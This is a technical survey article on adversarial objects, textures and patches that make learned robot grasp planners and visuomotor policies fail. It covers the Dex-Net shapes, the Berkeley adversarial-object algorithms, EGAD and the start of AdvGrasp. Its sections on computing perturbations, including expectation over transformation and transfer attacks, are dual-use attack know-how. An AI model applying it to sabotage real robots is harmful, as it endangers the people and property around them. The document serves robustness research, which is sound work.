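# Adversarial objects, textures and patches against learned robotic grasping and manipulation

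## How learned robots grasp and manipulate, and what counts as an adversarial object

An adversarial object is a physical object whose shape or surface someone has optimised or selected to make a given grasp, grasp planner or robot policy fail on it. Adversarial textures and patches work without changing any object's shape. A texture is a set of optimised colours on the surface of a three-dimensional object, and a patch is a flat optimised pattern that an attacker pastes into a camera image or prints and places in the scene. Researchers make adversarial objects, textures and patches mainly to find weaknesses in robots that use learned models to grasp and manipulate, but an attacker could use the same methods to make a robot fail.

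The idea of an adversarial object comes from image recognition, where researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully computed changes to a picture can make a neural network name the wrong object. Grasping is more complicated because once a gripper closes on a mug, friction and weight determine whether it holds, whatever the network predicted. Some mechanics is therefore needed to tell whether a grasp failed because the network was fooled or because the mug was slippery.

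### Holding an object with two fingers

A parallel-jaw gripper is a robot hand with two flat fingers that close towards each other along one line. Where a finger touches an object, the contact has a normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. The contact force splits into a part along the normal, $f_n$, and a part along the surface, $f_t$. Fingers can push but not pull, and friction limits the sideways part:

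$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the two materials. The forces that satisfy this inequality fill a cone around the normal, called the friction cone, with half-angle $\arctan\mu$. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses $\mu = 0.6$ in its grasping simulations, which gives a half-angle of about 31 degrees.

Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), illustrate the friction cone with a brick on a tilted board. Gravity pulls the brick straight down, so the board must push straight up to hold it still. The brick can rest there as long as the vertical lies inside the cone. Once the board tilts past that point, the brick slides regardless of its weight, though a tall brick may topple first.

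A two-finger gripper squeezes along the line between its contact points, so each contact must be able to carry a force in that direction. A grasp is antipodal when this line lies inside both friction cones. On opposite faces of a box, the line coincides with both surface normals, and even slight friction is enough. On a steep wedge, both faces may slope so that each normal points 35 degrees away from the line. At $\mu = 0.6$ the cones extend only about 31 degrees from the normals, so the wedge slips out however hard the gripper squeezes. Finger pads with $\mu = 0.8$ would hold it, because the cones then extend nearly 39 degrees. Any claim that a shape is hard to grasp therefore depends on an assumed friction coefficient.

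Squeezing is only half of it, since the object also has weight. A wrench is a force and a torque taken together as one six-number vector, and a held object stays put when all the wrenches on it cancel. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with contact points $c_i$, contact forces $f_i$, mass $m$ and centre $z$:

$$\sum_i \big(f_i,\; (c_i - z)\times f_i + \tau_i\big) + (m g,\, 0) = 0$$

The term $\tau_i$ is a twisting torque that a soft fingertip can transmit because it touches a patch of surface instead of a point. If two fingers hold a half-kilogram object, which weighs 4.9 newtons, and $\mu = 0.6$, each finger must press with at least 4.1 newtons to keep the object from sliding down. That is enough if the fingers hold it level with its centre of mass. If they hold it by one end, its weight also rotates it about the line between the fingers, and only the twisting friction of the pads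 resists that rotation. Two ideal point contacts could not resist it. For this reason, according to Manipulation Notes' *grasp analysis*, a grasp on a three-dimensional object needs two soft contacts or three hard ones to have force closure, which is the ability to withstand every possible outside wrench.

Force closure is a yes-or-no property, so engineers also measure a grasp's margin, commonly as the size of the smallest disturbing wrench that would break it. Graspability, how reliably an object can be held, is always defined in terms of such a metric or the performance of a particular planner.

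### Grasp planners trained on data

A robot cannot run these calculations directly on an unfamiliar object because it sees only one side of the object through a noisy sensor and does not know the mass or friction. Instead, a grasp-quality network scores how likely a proposed grasp is to succeed.

In *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) built the standard example, GQ-CNN, and computed its training labels from mechanics. They sampled up to 100 antipodal grasps on each of 1,500 3D models, then calculated each grasp's average disturbance margin under random variation in object pose, gripper pose and friction coefficient. A grasp counted as a success if that average passed a threshold and the gripper hit nothing on its approach. They paired the grasps with rendered depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance from the camera, to produce 6.7 million training examples.

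GQ-CNN takes two inputs: a depth image of 32 by 32 pixels, centred on the candidate grasp and rotated to line up with it, and the gripper's distance from the camera. It returns a number between 0 and 1. To plan a grasp, the robot finds several hundred antipodal pairs of points in its depth image, scores each one and executes the best:

$$\pi(y) = \arg\max_{u \in C} Q(u, y)$$

where $y$ is the depth image, $C$ the set of candidates and $Q$ the network. On 40 household objects the planner rated 69 grasps as robust and only one of them failed.

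GQ-CNN receives no colour input, so a printed pattern can affect it only by disturbing the depth sensor. The robot executes the highest-scoring grasp candidate, so an attack has to change which candidate ranks first, and lowering every score by the same amount has no effect.

Dex-Net grasps come straight down onto the table, so a position, an angle and a depth describe them fully. A 6-DoF grasp detector can propose grasps from any direction, so it describes each gripper pose with three position and three rotation coordinates. It takes as input a depth image or a point cloud (a set of measured 3D surface points). *MVB-Grasp* (2026) writes each pose as a matrix that combines a rotation $R$ and a position $t$, and draws 800 scored candidates per scene from a detector called GraspGen. GraspGen's generator refines random poses into plausible grasps for the given point cloud, and its discriminator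 estimates how likely each one is to work.

The discriminator is the component most similar to GQ-CNN. An older detector, 6-DOF GraspNet, scored a pose by adding points of the gripper to the object's point cloud and classifying the combined cloud. The discriminator in *GraspGen* (2025) instead takes the pose as input and reuses the generator's encoding of the object. In a direct comparison, it classified good and bad grasps more accurately. GraspGen's successor, *GraspGen-X* (2026), adds a description of the gripper so that one model can work with grippers it was not trained on. Because the generator and discriminator both depend on the same point cloud, distorted points can degrade both the proposed grasps and their ranking.

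### Policies that turn images into movement

A visuomotor policy never has to state where the grasp is. It is a learned function from camera images, and often joint readings, to robot actions, and the grasp happens somewhere along the way. The basic recipe is behaviour cloning: people operate the robot by hand, and training adjusts the policy until its output matches what the person did at each moment. With observations $o$ and recorded actions $a$, the objective is

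$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

Nothing in this loss mentions contact, friction or whether the object left the table.

Averaging causes trouble when people solve the same task in different ways, some passing an obstacle on the left and some on the right. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced an approach that copes with this. A diffusion policy produces a sequence of actions by removing noise from a random one step by step. As *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024) sets it out, the policy draws a random sequence $A^K$ and repeats $K$ times

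$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A^k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $O$ the current observation, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the size of each step and of the fresh noise. The image enters at every one of the $K$ steps. Across 15 tasks from four benchmarks the method beat earlier ones by 46.9% on average.

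A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large visuomotor policy that also takes a written instruction. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) describes how OpenVLA, a widely used open model, turns these inputs into actions. Two image encoders represent the camera image as 256 patches, and a small network converts these into the format that a language model, Llama 2 7B, uses for words. The language model takes the patches and the instruction as one sequence and produces seven tokens, each conditioned on those before it. A fixed decoder turns the tokens into seven numbers that command the motion of the hand and the gripper. OpenVLA uses only the current image and no history. Other VLAs, such as π0, output a short sequence of continuous actions, called a chunk, all at once.

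World action models (WAMs) both predict how the scene will change and choose actions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, coined the term for their 14-billion-parameter model DreamZero and earlier models of the same type. DreamZero takes past and present camera frames, an instruction and the robot's joint state, and outputs future video frames and the corresponding actions. Mathematically, this amounts to predicting the video first and then inferring which movements would produce it, but one network learns both jointly. Cascaded designs split the job between two networks. The field moved away from them because, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), errors in the predicted video reach the actions uncorrected. The definition of a WAM is somewhat loose, and *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) includes any policy that couples its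 actions to predicted observations while it runs, even if it contains no separate world model.

### Closed loops and the LIBERO benchmark

With GQ-CNN, the robot carries out a single decision, whereas a policy chooses actions repeatedly, and each action changes the next image. A full attempt of this kind is called a closed-loop rollout. With a diffusion policy, as *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes it, the robot executes a sequence of actions, observes the result and generates the next sequence. DreamZero also replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each chunk of actions, which stops its own errors from accumulating. That should help little against a patch on the table, because the patch also appears in the real frames.

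Closed-loop control can help or hinder an attacker. A small error in the hand's position can grow until the robot reaches a state absent from the policy's training data, or the policy can correct the error using later observations. An attack that changes the predicted action on stored images therefore may or may not make the task fail. The measure that matters is the closed-loop success rate, the share of rollouts that finish the task, compared with and without the attack.

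Many VLA experiments take this figure from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it to study robots that learn one task after another. They wrote 130 tasks and recorded 50 human demonstrations for each. A task succeeds when a set of logical conditions becomes true in the simulator, for instance that the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open. Later work mostly uses four suites of ten tasks:

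| Suite | What the tasks have in common | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls present | Which bowl, identified by its location |
| Object | Pick up an object and place it | The object |
| Goal | Same objects in the same layout | What the robot should do with them |
| Long | Several steps per task | Objects, layouts and goals together |

For these suites, *Libra-VLA* (2026) uses a training set of 1,693 episodes, recorded at ten frames a second and averaging about 16 seconds each. Episodes of that length give a policy many chances to recover, but they also give an attack many frames to act on. When a task fails, LIBERO's success test records that the bowl never reached the plate, but not whether the robot dropped it, missed it or went somewhere else.

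### How attackers compute a perturbation

Most attacks solve an optimisation problem of one form. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model do as badly as possible while staying under a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\delta\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the model under attack. For a classifier it measures how wrong the label is, for a grasp planner it may be a drop in grasp quality, and for a policy it can be the distance between the actions with and without the change. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this last loss when changing the colours on objects. An attack is untargeted if any failure counts as success, and targeted if the model must produce a particular wrong output, which is usually harder to achieve.

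The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each input number should change to raise the loss. An attacker with black-box access has neither, but can try many candidates and watch what the robot does, or optimise on a model they own and hope the attack also works on the robot's model, which is called transfer. Transfer is the more worrying possibility in practice, because an outsider rarely has the robot's weights.

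White-box access does not guarantee that a perturbation will work on a physical object. A perturbation computed for a single image changes particular pixels. If the camera moves a few centimetres, the same spot on the object falls on different pixels, at a different size and under different light, with new sensor noise, so the changes no longer line up with the object. This problem is worse for robots than for photographs because the arm, the object and sometimes the camera move during a rollout.

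Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the fix that nearly all physical attacks now borrow, expectation over transformation (EOT). It optimises a perturbation on average over random viewpoints, lighting and positions:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

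Here $x$ is the original texture or image, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the wrong label the attacker wants. $T$ is a distribution of transformations, and $d$ measures how different the two versions look after transformation $t$. At each step the attacker samples a batch of transformations, renders the texture under each, averages the gradients and adjusts the texture. The published procedure subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$ times the visible difference, instead of using the hard limit.

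Athalye and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. They altered flat images and the textures of three-dimensional models so that the classifier would give each a randomly chosen wrong label. It gave that label in 96.4% of simulated transformations for the images and 83.4% for the models. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour, adding printing errors and camera noise to $T$, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs and identified it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso, also as intended, in 59 and identified it correctly in 10. Two objects are a small sample, but they show that adversarial objects can be physically made.

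An adversarial change has to be larger to work across a wider range of transformations. In these experiments, the average visible difference per pixel was about a hundred times greater for the three-dimensional models than for the flat images. A texture meant to work from every side of a table is therefore likely to be noticeable.

EOT also addresses only what the camera sees. An object with no antipodal pair of faces slips out of the gripper whatever the lighting. A stickier finger pad could let the robot hold it, as could a 3D printer that rounds off the object's critical edge.

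### Three kinds of failure

A robot can fail to grasp an object for different reasons, and the literature on adversarial objects doesn't always separate them. Three labels apply to every case from the Dex-Net objects onwards.

The object may be **physically harder to hold**. Its surfaces may have few antipodal pairs, or its weight may sit where the fingers cannot balance it, so even a planner with perfect knowledge would struggle. A Berkeley group designed its 2019 adversarial objects to be hard to grasp in this way.

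The model may have **misjudged the object**, ranking a bad grasp above the good ones available. This happens even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues show a scene in which a grasp that GraspNet scores highly fails and one that it scores low succeeds. They conclude that attacking a grasp-quality network does not necessarily disrupt the grasp itself. That is true, but a robot that executes the top-ranked grasp will still drop objects if the attack puts a bad grasp at the top.

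The policy can also **output wrong actions**. The mug is still as easy to hold, but the arm stops short of it or reaches for the patch instead. Visuomotor policies have no separate grasp score to inspect, so it's often impossible to tell whether the model assessed the mug incorrectly or failed at a later step in computing the action.

Simple controls can distinguish these cases. If another planner, or a person working the gripper by remote control, picks the object up without trouble, the object isn't truly harder to hold. If a blank sheet of paper in the same place causes as many failures as the printed patch, the optimised pattern contributed nothing. Changes of shape are harder to diagnose because one dent can both worsen the contact and mislead the network. Separating the two effects requires calculating grasp quality from the object's true geometry and comparing it with the network's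 score.

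## Shapes made hard to grasp: the Dex-Net objects, the Berkeley adversarial objects and EGAD

Grasping researchers chose their first adversarial objects by eye. For the 2017 tests of Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues 3D-printed eight shapes with features such as smooth curved surfaces and narrow openings, which leave a two-finger gripper few good places to grip. They did not optimise the shapes against GQ-CNN or any other planner. Later groups generated shapes by algorithm, first to defeat one measure of graspability and then to cover a range from easy to difficult.

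### Eight shapes chosen for difficulty

Each object also had to fit in the workspace, weigh less than 250 grams and stand more than a centimetre high. In each trial an operator shook the object in a box and tipped it onto the table, then an ABB YuMi robot with silicone fingertips attempted one grasp. The grasp counted as a success if the gripper still held the object after lifting, carrying and shaking it. The operators did not know which planner they were testing.

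Each planner had 80 attempts, ten per object, and GQ-CNN succeeded in 93% of its attempts. Mahler and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on 189,000 synthetic examples made from the same eight objects, so it already knew them from training. Another planner, which matched the camera's point cloud to stored 3D models and looked up a precomputed grasp, reached 95%.

Picking at random among the antipodal pairs in the depth image still worked 58% of the time, so with soft fingertips these shapes offered plenty of workable grasps, and a planner mainly had to avoid the bad ones. GQ-CNN did this better than its scores suggest. It gave only 43% of its chosen grasps a better than even chance of success, but about nine in ten of the rest succeeded too. The low scores did no harm because only the ranking matters when choosing a grasp.

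On ten unfamiliar household objects, a GQ-CNN without the fine-tuning succeeded 80% of the time. The samples are too small to conclude much from that difference, but a network trained on the printed shapes could clearly grasp them. When GQ-CNN failed, on these or other objects, it was usually because the depth sensor missed thin parts of the object or the fingers hit the object in a narrow gap. In both cases the planner chose a bad grasp when another could have worked.

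In *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018) of Queensland University of Technology then used the eight shapes to test GG-CNN, a new network that had never trained on them. GG-CNN outputs a grasp quality, angle and gripper width for every pixel of a depth image in one pass. It has about 62,000 parameters, compared with roughly 18 million for GQ-CNN, and can update the grasp up to 50 times a second. Its training data came from 885 images of real objects on which people had marked good and bad grasps.

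The experimenters moved each object while the robot was reaching for it. GG-CNN succeeded in 83% of attempts on the eight printed shapes and 88% on twelve household items, a modest difference for a set called "adversarial". The shapes' main advantage was that any laboratory could print identical copies. Morrison and colleagues proposed the shapes and household items together as a standard test set of 20 objects.

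### How far two faces must tilt

Making a shape hard to hold on purpose requires knowing how much to change it. Suppose two opposite faces of an object are inclined to each other at an angle $\theta$, like the sides of a wedge, and two fingers squeeze it symmetrically, each with force $F$. Each surface normal then points $\theta/2$ away from the line between the fingers. The force at each contact has a part $F\cos(\theta/2)$ pressing into the surface and a part $F\sin(\theta/2)$ acting along it. By the friction limit $\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$, the object slips when

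$$F\sin\frac{\theta}{2} > \mu F\cos\frac{\theta}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tan\frac{\theta}{2} > \mu$$

The force $F$ cancels out, and a symmetrical squeeze is the best case. If the robot aligns its fingers squarely with one face, the whole angle is at the other contact, and the object slips when $\tan\theta > \mu$.

| Friction coefficient | Largest angle held, symmetrical squeeze | Largest angle held, fingers square to one face |
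|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11° | 6° |
| 0.3 | 33° | 17° |
| 0.5 | 53° | 27° |
| 0.8 | 77° | 39° |

Hard, smooth fingertips typically have a friction coefficient of 0.1, and they can slip when an object's faces are tilted too slightly to notice at a glance. Rubber pads, at 0.5 or above, hold the same object easily. To make rubber pads slip through tilt alone, a designer would have to turn a box into an obvious wedge.

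The calculation leaves out twisting torque and the object's weight, which uses up some of the available friction. It also covers only one pair of faces. A robot can turn its gripper and try another pair, so a designer has to make every pair the gripper can reach hard to grasp.

### Three algorithms for lowering graspability

In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) at Berkeley wrote algorithms to generate adversarial grasp objects, which they defined as physically similar to a given object but much less graspable for a specified grasping policy. The similarity requirement is essential because without it, a ball wider than the gripper's opening would qualify.

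Their algorithms targeted the reliability measure of Dex-Net 1.0, the predecessor of the system that produced GQ-CNN. According to Berkeley AUTOLAB's *Dex-Net* project page, this measure is the estimated probability that a grasp has force closure when the object's pose, the gripper's pose and the friction are uncertain. One can estimate such a probability from the exact 3D model by varying these quantities at random and counting how often the grasp still has force closure. The calculation uses only mechanics, without a camera image or a trained network.

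The inclined faces show how such a measure changes with shape. For Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues drew friction coefficients from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With that distribution and no position errors, a symmetrical squeeze practically always holds on faces inclined at 10° to each other. It holds in about 91% of draws at 40°, half at 53° and about 22% at 60°.

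This gives a probability for one grasp, but an object has many possible grasps. Wang, Tseng and colleagues summarised their probabilities with the 75th percentile, according to Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020) in *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset*, which uses the same method. The percentile describes how an object's better grasps score without depending on a single lucky sample. It can fall sharply even when one excellent grasp remains, which a good planner would find.

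Two of the algorithms edit an existing mesh, a surface made of triangles that meet at points called vertices. Both look for antipodal faces and move their vertices so that the faces no longer oppose each other.

The random version moves the vertices by random amounts, within geometric constraints that keep the shape similar to the original. An IEEE Spectrum article by Evan Ackerman, which Low (2019) reposted as *Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp*, describes this process for a cuboctahedron, a solid with eight triangular and six square faces. The researchers kept perturbing its vertices in simulation until no two surfaces directly opposed each other.

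The systematic version replaces random movements with regular ones. Ackerman's simplest example is a cube with a shallow pyramid on three of its six faces, each opposite a face that remains flat. A cube has three pairs of opposite faces, so the three pyramids leave no pair with two flat faces. The shallowest pyramid slopes at 10 degrees. On a cube four centimetres wide, it would rise about three and a half millimetres at its centre.

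Editing vertices is awkward for complicated shapes and produces one altered object at a time. The third algorithm instead generates families of new shapes. It represents each shape as a discrete signed distance function, a three-dimensional grid in which every cell stores the distance to the nearest point on the surface, with opposite signs inside and outside. The surface lies where the sign changes. A network can output this grid directly, and it can add a hole or join two parts without rearranging a mesh.

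The search over these grids combines two existing techniques, the cross-entropy method and a generative adversarial network (GAN). The cross-entropy method optimises without gradients by drawing many candidates from a probability distribution, scoring them, refitting the distribution to the best ones and repeating. Mahler and colleagues had used it to search for good grasps, with a mixture of bell curves as the distribution. Such a mixture would be a poor source of shapes, because the cells it chose would mostly form scattered specks. A GAN is better suited. It trains a generator, which produces examples, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones, and this makes the generator's output increasingly realistic.

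In outline, the combined method works like this:

1. Train the GAN on signed distance functions of ordinary shapes from one class, such as bottles.
2. Generate a batch of new shapes and calculate the graspability of each.
3. Keep the least graspable shapes.
4. Retrain the GAN on those, so that its next batch resembles them, and repeat.

The word "adversarial" has two meanings here. In the GAN, it refers to training the generator against a discriminator, which pushes the generator towards plausible shapes. The resulting objects are adversarial to a gripper because the least graspable shapes are selected.

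Wang, Tseng and colleagues ran all three algorithms on intersected cylinders, intersected prisms and bottles from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. Graspability fell by these amounts:

| Algorithm | Intersected cylinders | Intersected prisms | ShapeNet bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Systematic perturbation | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| Cross-entropy method with GAN | 22% | 36% | 17% |

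Randomly perturbing vertices worked at least as well as systematically perturbing them on every class. The GAN was about three times as effective as perturbation on prisms but weaker on the other two classes, possibly because intersected prisms have many flat, parallel faces. Small constrained edits may leave some pairs of faces usable for grasping, whereas a generator can change their overall arrangement. Graspability fell by 11 to 36%, so these objects are harder to hold but not impossible.

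### What happened to the printed objects

The group 3D-printed objects from the algorithms, and Wang, Tseng and colleagues report that all three algorithms reduced graspability in both simulations and physical experiments. Ackerman's article describes preliminary tests in which a parallel-jaw gripper with point-contact fingers tried to pick up the adversarial cubes and cuboctahedrons. The gripper succeeded in 13% of attempts, although a Dex-Net policy run on each object in simulation had predicted success every time.

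Ackerman doesn't report the number of trials, and these shapes differ from the three classes in the table above, so the 13% does not measure how well the table's percentages carry over to plastic. It still raises the question of why a prediction based on mechanics was so far off.

Fingertip friction is a more likely explanation for the test result than sensor error. If the policy assumed a friction coefficient near 0.5, as Dex-Net 2.0 does, a 10-degree slope would barely affect its prediction. With a coefficient of 0.1, the same slope is close to the limit of what friction can hold even for a perfectly symmetrical squeeze, and well past it if the fingers line up with the flat face. Ackerman suggests that a 3D sensor might miss such a shallow slope, so that most robots would take the object for an ordinary cube. That could well happen in a warehouse, but it doesn't explain this test, because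 the policy had planned its grasps on the simulated object.

Point-contact fingers also do little to stop an object from rotating between them, but that weakness alone cannot explain the failures. A caption in Tech in Japan's *Special objects that are difficult to grab robots*, a translated copy of the article, describes the same type of gripper holding an ordinary cube and failing on the adversarial one, so the pyramids must have contributed.

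People also have trouble with these objects when they give up the advantages of a human hand. According to another caption in the translated article, the researchers put on thimbles, pinched the objects with two fingers and found them difficult to lift. In Fast Company's *Why it's so hard for robots to get a grip*, a journalist describes trying to hold a lumpy printed shape from the same laboratory between thumb and forefinger, only for it to slip out at once. These are anecdotes, but they are the relevant control because a person can see the object clearly and still drop it.

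The Berkeley objects therefore belong mainly among those that are physically harder to hold, at least for two hard fingers. The policy also wrongly predicted certain success, but that mistake was probably about the gripper, not the object's shape. A different gripper would change the result. For example, a suction cup could seal against any of the cube's three remaining flat faces. Ackerman reports that the group planned to test suction and other grippers next.

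None of the three algorithms optimised a shape against a trained grasp network. The 100% prediction came from a "Dex-Net policy" whose version Ackerman does not specify. Even if it used GQ-CNN, nobody had designed the objects to mislead that network, so the test is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead it. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues later criticised research on grasping attacks for considering only networks' predictions. That criticism hardly applies to shapes optimised on a mechanical measure.

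### Evolving a set of objects from easy to hard

The Queensland group created the Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset (EGAD) for a different purpose. Morrison and colleagues listed 22 papers on grasp detection and found that most had tested on household objects the researchers chose themselves, which makes success rates hard to compare. The five that had used the eight Dex-Net shapes all came from Berkeley or the Queensland group itself. EGAD extends the idea of printable test objects to more than 2,000 shapes, arranged by how complex they are and how hard they are to grasp.

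Shape complexity depends on how varied the curvature is. At each vertex $j$ of the mesh, one adds up the angles $\phi_i$ of the triangles that meet there and subtracts the total from a full turn:

$$\Phi_j = 2\pi - \sum_i \phi_i$$

On a flat surface the angles add up to a full turn, so the deficit is zero. At the corner of a cube, three right angles leave a deficit of $\pi/2$. At a saddle point the angles exceed a full turn, and the deficit is negative. Morrison and colleagues sort the deficits into the bins of a histogram and compute its entropy, where $p(\Phi_b)$ is the share of vertices in bin $b$:

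$$H = -\sum_b p(\Phi_b)\log p(\Phi_b)$$

A cube with vertices only at its eight corners has zero entropy because they all fall in one bin. A crumpled lump has peaks, hollows and saddles that vary widely in sharpness, so its entropy is high.

To measure grasp difficulty, Morrison and colleagues sample 100 antipodal grasps per object and calculate a robust version of the Ferrari-Canny metric, the disturbance margin described earlier, for each grasp. The object's score is the 75th percentile of these values, and lower scores mean harder objects. EGAD covers scores from 0.004 down to 0.0005. Dex-Net 2.0 required 0.002 for a grasp to count as robust, so if the two projects scale the metric in the same way, at least three quarters of the sampled grasps on EGAD's hardest objects fall far below that threshold.

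An algorithm that only minimised this score would produce many variations on a few difficult shapes. Morrison and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm designed to fill a space of possibilities rather than find a single best answer. They divided complexity and difficulty into 25 levels each, giving a grid of 625 cells, and allowed up to four objects per cell.

Each object starts as a small neural network called a compositional pattern producing network. The network takes the coordinates of a point in space, along with its distances from the centre and from the three axes, and returns a number. Points where the number passes a threshold are solid. The program evaluates the network on a grid of 25 by 25 by 25 points and turns the resulting rough solid into a smooth mesh. It keeps only the largest piece and removes features too small to print. Because the network receives distances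 as well as coordinates, many of the objects are symmetrical.

In each round the algorithm picks 100 of these networks from the grid and alters them by adding or removing nodes and connections, changing weights, and sometimes combining two networks. It then builds the new shapes, measures their complexity and difficulty, and puts each in its cell. If a cell has more than four objects, the algorithm discards the one most similar to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole collection. After 2,000 rounds the grid held 2,331 objects, 93% of its capacity. The 1,497 Dex-Net 2.0 models that Morrison and colleagues placed in the same grid covered 37% of it. The YCB set, a widely used collection of household objects, covered 3%.

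The cells that stayed empty are in two corners of the grid, one for very simple shapes that are hard to grasp and the other for very complex shapes that are easy to grasp. The Berkeley cube would probably fall outside the first corner, although it looks as if it belongs there, because a metric that assumes a friction coefficient near 0.5 would rate its 10-degree slopes as easy to hold.

### What 980 grasps on EGAD showed

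For physical tests, an automated procedure selected 49 objects spread over a seven-by-seven grid. Letters from A to G mark increasing difficulty and numbers from 0 to 6 mark increasing complexity, so A0 is the easiest and simplest object and G6 the most difficult and complex. Anyone can print the set to suit a particular gripper by scaling each object so that the smallest side of its bounding box is at most 80% of the gripper's opening. Enlarging an object changes its graspability in a way that depends on its shape, so two laboratories that test different grippers on the same shop-bought mug are not running the same test.

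Morrison and colleagues tested GG-CNN on a Franka Panda arm with silicone fingertips. The robot made 20 attempts on each object, 980 in total, and had to hold the object 40 centimetres above the table. It succeeded in 58% of attempts overall, 69% on the seven easiest objects and 40% on the seven hardest.

The calculated difficulty therefore predicts the general trend in real grasps, but the exceptions reveal more about why grasps fail. The robot grasped object C1 and its neighbour D1 much less reliably than the objects around them because GG-CNN measured the depth of a grasp from its centre point, so the fingers closed too near the top. The same error affected round objects in the easiest rows. On E0, a long object with sloping sides, the network repeatedly predicted grasps across the slopes, although the flat ends offered a stable hold. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the training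 data, in which people had nearly always marked long objects for grasping across the middle.

These are misjudgements, and they stand out on EGAD because some of these objects had been rated easy on mechanical grounds. A set made up only of physically difficult shapes could easily have hidden them, since every failure could have been blamed on the shape.

Object C2 exposed a different limitation. GG-CNN only proposes grasps straight down, and C2 has few places where a gripper can hold it from above. The object may be graspable from the side, but the planner cannot consider those grasps, so a better quality score would not fix the problem.

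Other objects were easier to grasp than their ratings suggested. E5 and D6 have bumpy surfaces with many sharp protrusions, on which a rigid finger would rock, but the soft silicone fingertips conformed to the bumps and held. G3 and F5 also had high success rates because GG-CNN predicts how far to open the gripper, which let the robot reach into narrow places without hitting other parts of the object. An object's difficulty rating thus depends on the contact model used to calculate it. The same is true of the Berkeley cube, which hard fingers made far more difficult to grasp than predicted.

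### Searching for failures and covering a range

The Berkeley algorithms and EGAD use closely related measures of graspability, and even the same percentile, but for different purposes. Wang, Tseng and colleagues start from a particular object and look for a similar one that is much harder to hold. A success shows that such an object exists, but not how often a robot would meet one, and the object may be harmless to a planner with a different gripper. EGAD's objects don't imitate an original, so none of them is a hard shape made to look like an easy one. Comparing results across EGAD's rows and columns shows where a planner starts to fail, and different planners can be compared fairly on the same objects.

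The objects in EGAD's hardest rows were selected for low grasp-quality scores, so they are adversarial in the same loose sense as the eight Dex-Net shapes, unlike those in its easy rows. GG-CNN was not used in the selection, so its 40% success rate in the hardest row does not estimate what an attacker with access to that network could achieve. A search aimed at GG-CNN might well have found easy-looking objects on which it did worse.

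Researchers in 2026 use EGAD for both training and testing. *MoDex* (2026), on robot hands that grasp several objects at once, adds EGAD objects to its training set to make the shapes more varied and complex. It tests on 48 other EGAD objects, two from each of 24 complexity levels, without using the difficulty axis. *Skeleton-Guided Geometry-Aware Auto-Labeling for Robotic Grasping* (2026) simulates the 49 evaluation objects to examine the limits of top-down grasping, the problem seen with object C2 six years earlier.

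The older Dex-Net shapes are still used. *EquiGQNet* (2026), a grasp-quality network that reads point clouds, includes them in its simulated tests, with 100 grasp attempts per object. The test enlarges them by a factor of 1.6 because the original gripper opened to about 50 millimetres and the new one opens to 80. This keeps the objects about the same size relative to the gripper, although a solid print would weigh about four times as much.

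Neither set has become the single standard that Morrison and colleagues hoped for. *A Benchmarking Study of Vision-based Robotic Grasping Algorithms* (2025) compares planners on two robot arms with ten YCB household objects, including a banana, a mug and a screwdriver. It tests the effect of size with three otherwise identical clamps, though a printed set can provide the same shape at any scale.

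## AdvGrasp: deforming an object against one chosen grasp

The Berkeley algorithms and EGAD evaluate an object across many possible grasps. *AdvGrasp*, which Wang, Han and colleagues presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, starts with an object and one grasp that works, then deforms the object so that this grasp holds less well. Its inputs are a 3D model of the object and the details of the grasp. It optimises only mechanical quantities and does not attack a neural network.

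AdvGrasp keeps the grasp fixed while it deforms the object, so an object can count as adversarial even if a grip two centimetres further along would hold it well. This setup matches a robot that looks up stored grasps for products it recognises, as one planner in the 2017 Dex-Net tests did. A robot that plans a new grasp from its camera might grip the deformed object somewhere else, and the experiments do not cover that case.

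### Lift capability and grasp stability

The first target is lift capability, the ratio of the object's weight to the finger force needed to hold it up:

$$LC = \max_{F \in \mathcal{G}(w_g)} \frac{\|w_g\|}{\|F\|}$$

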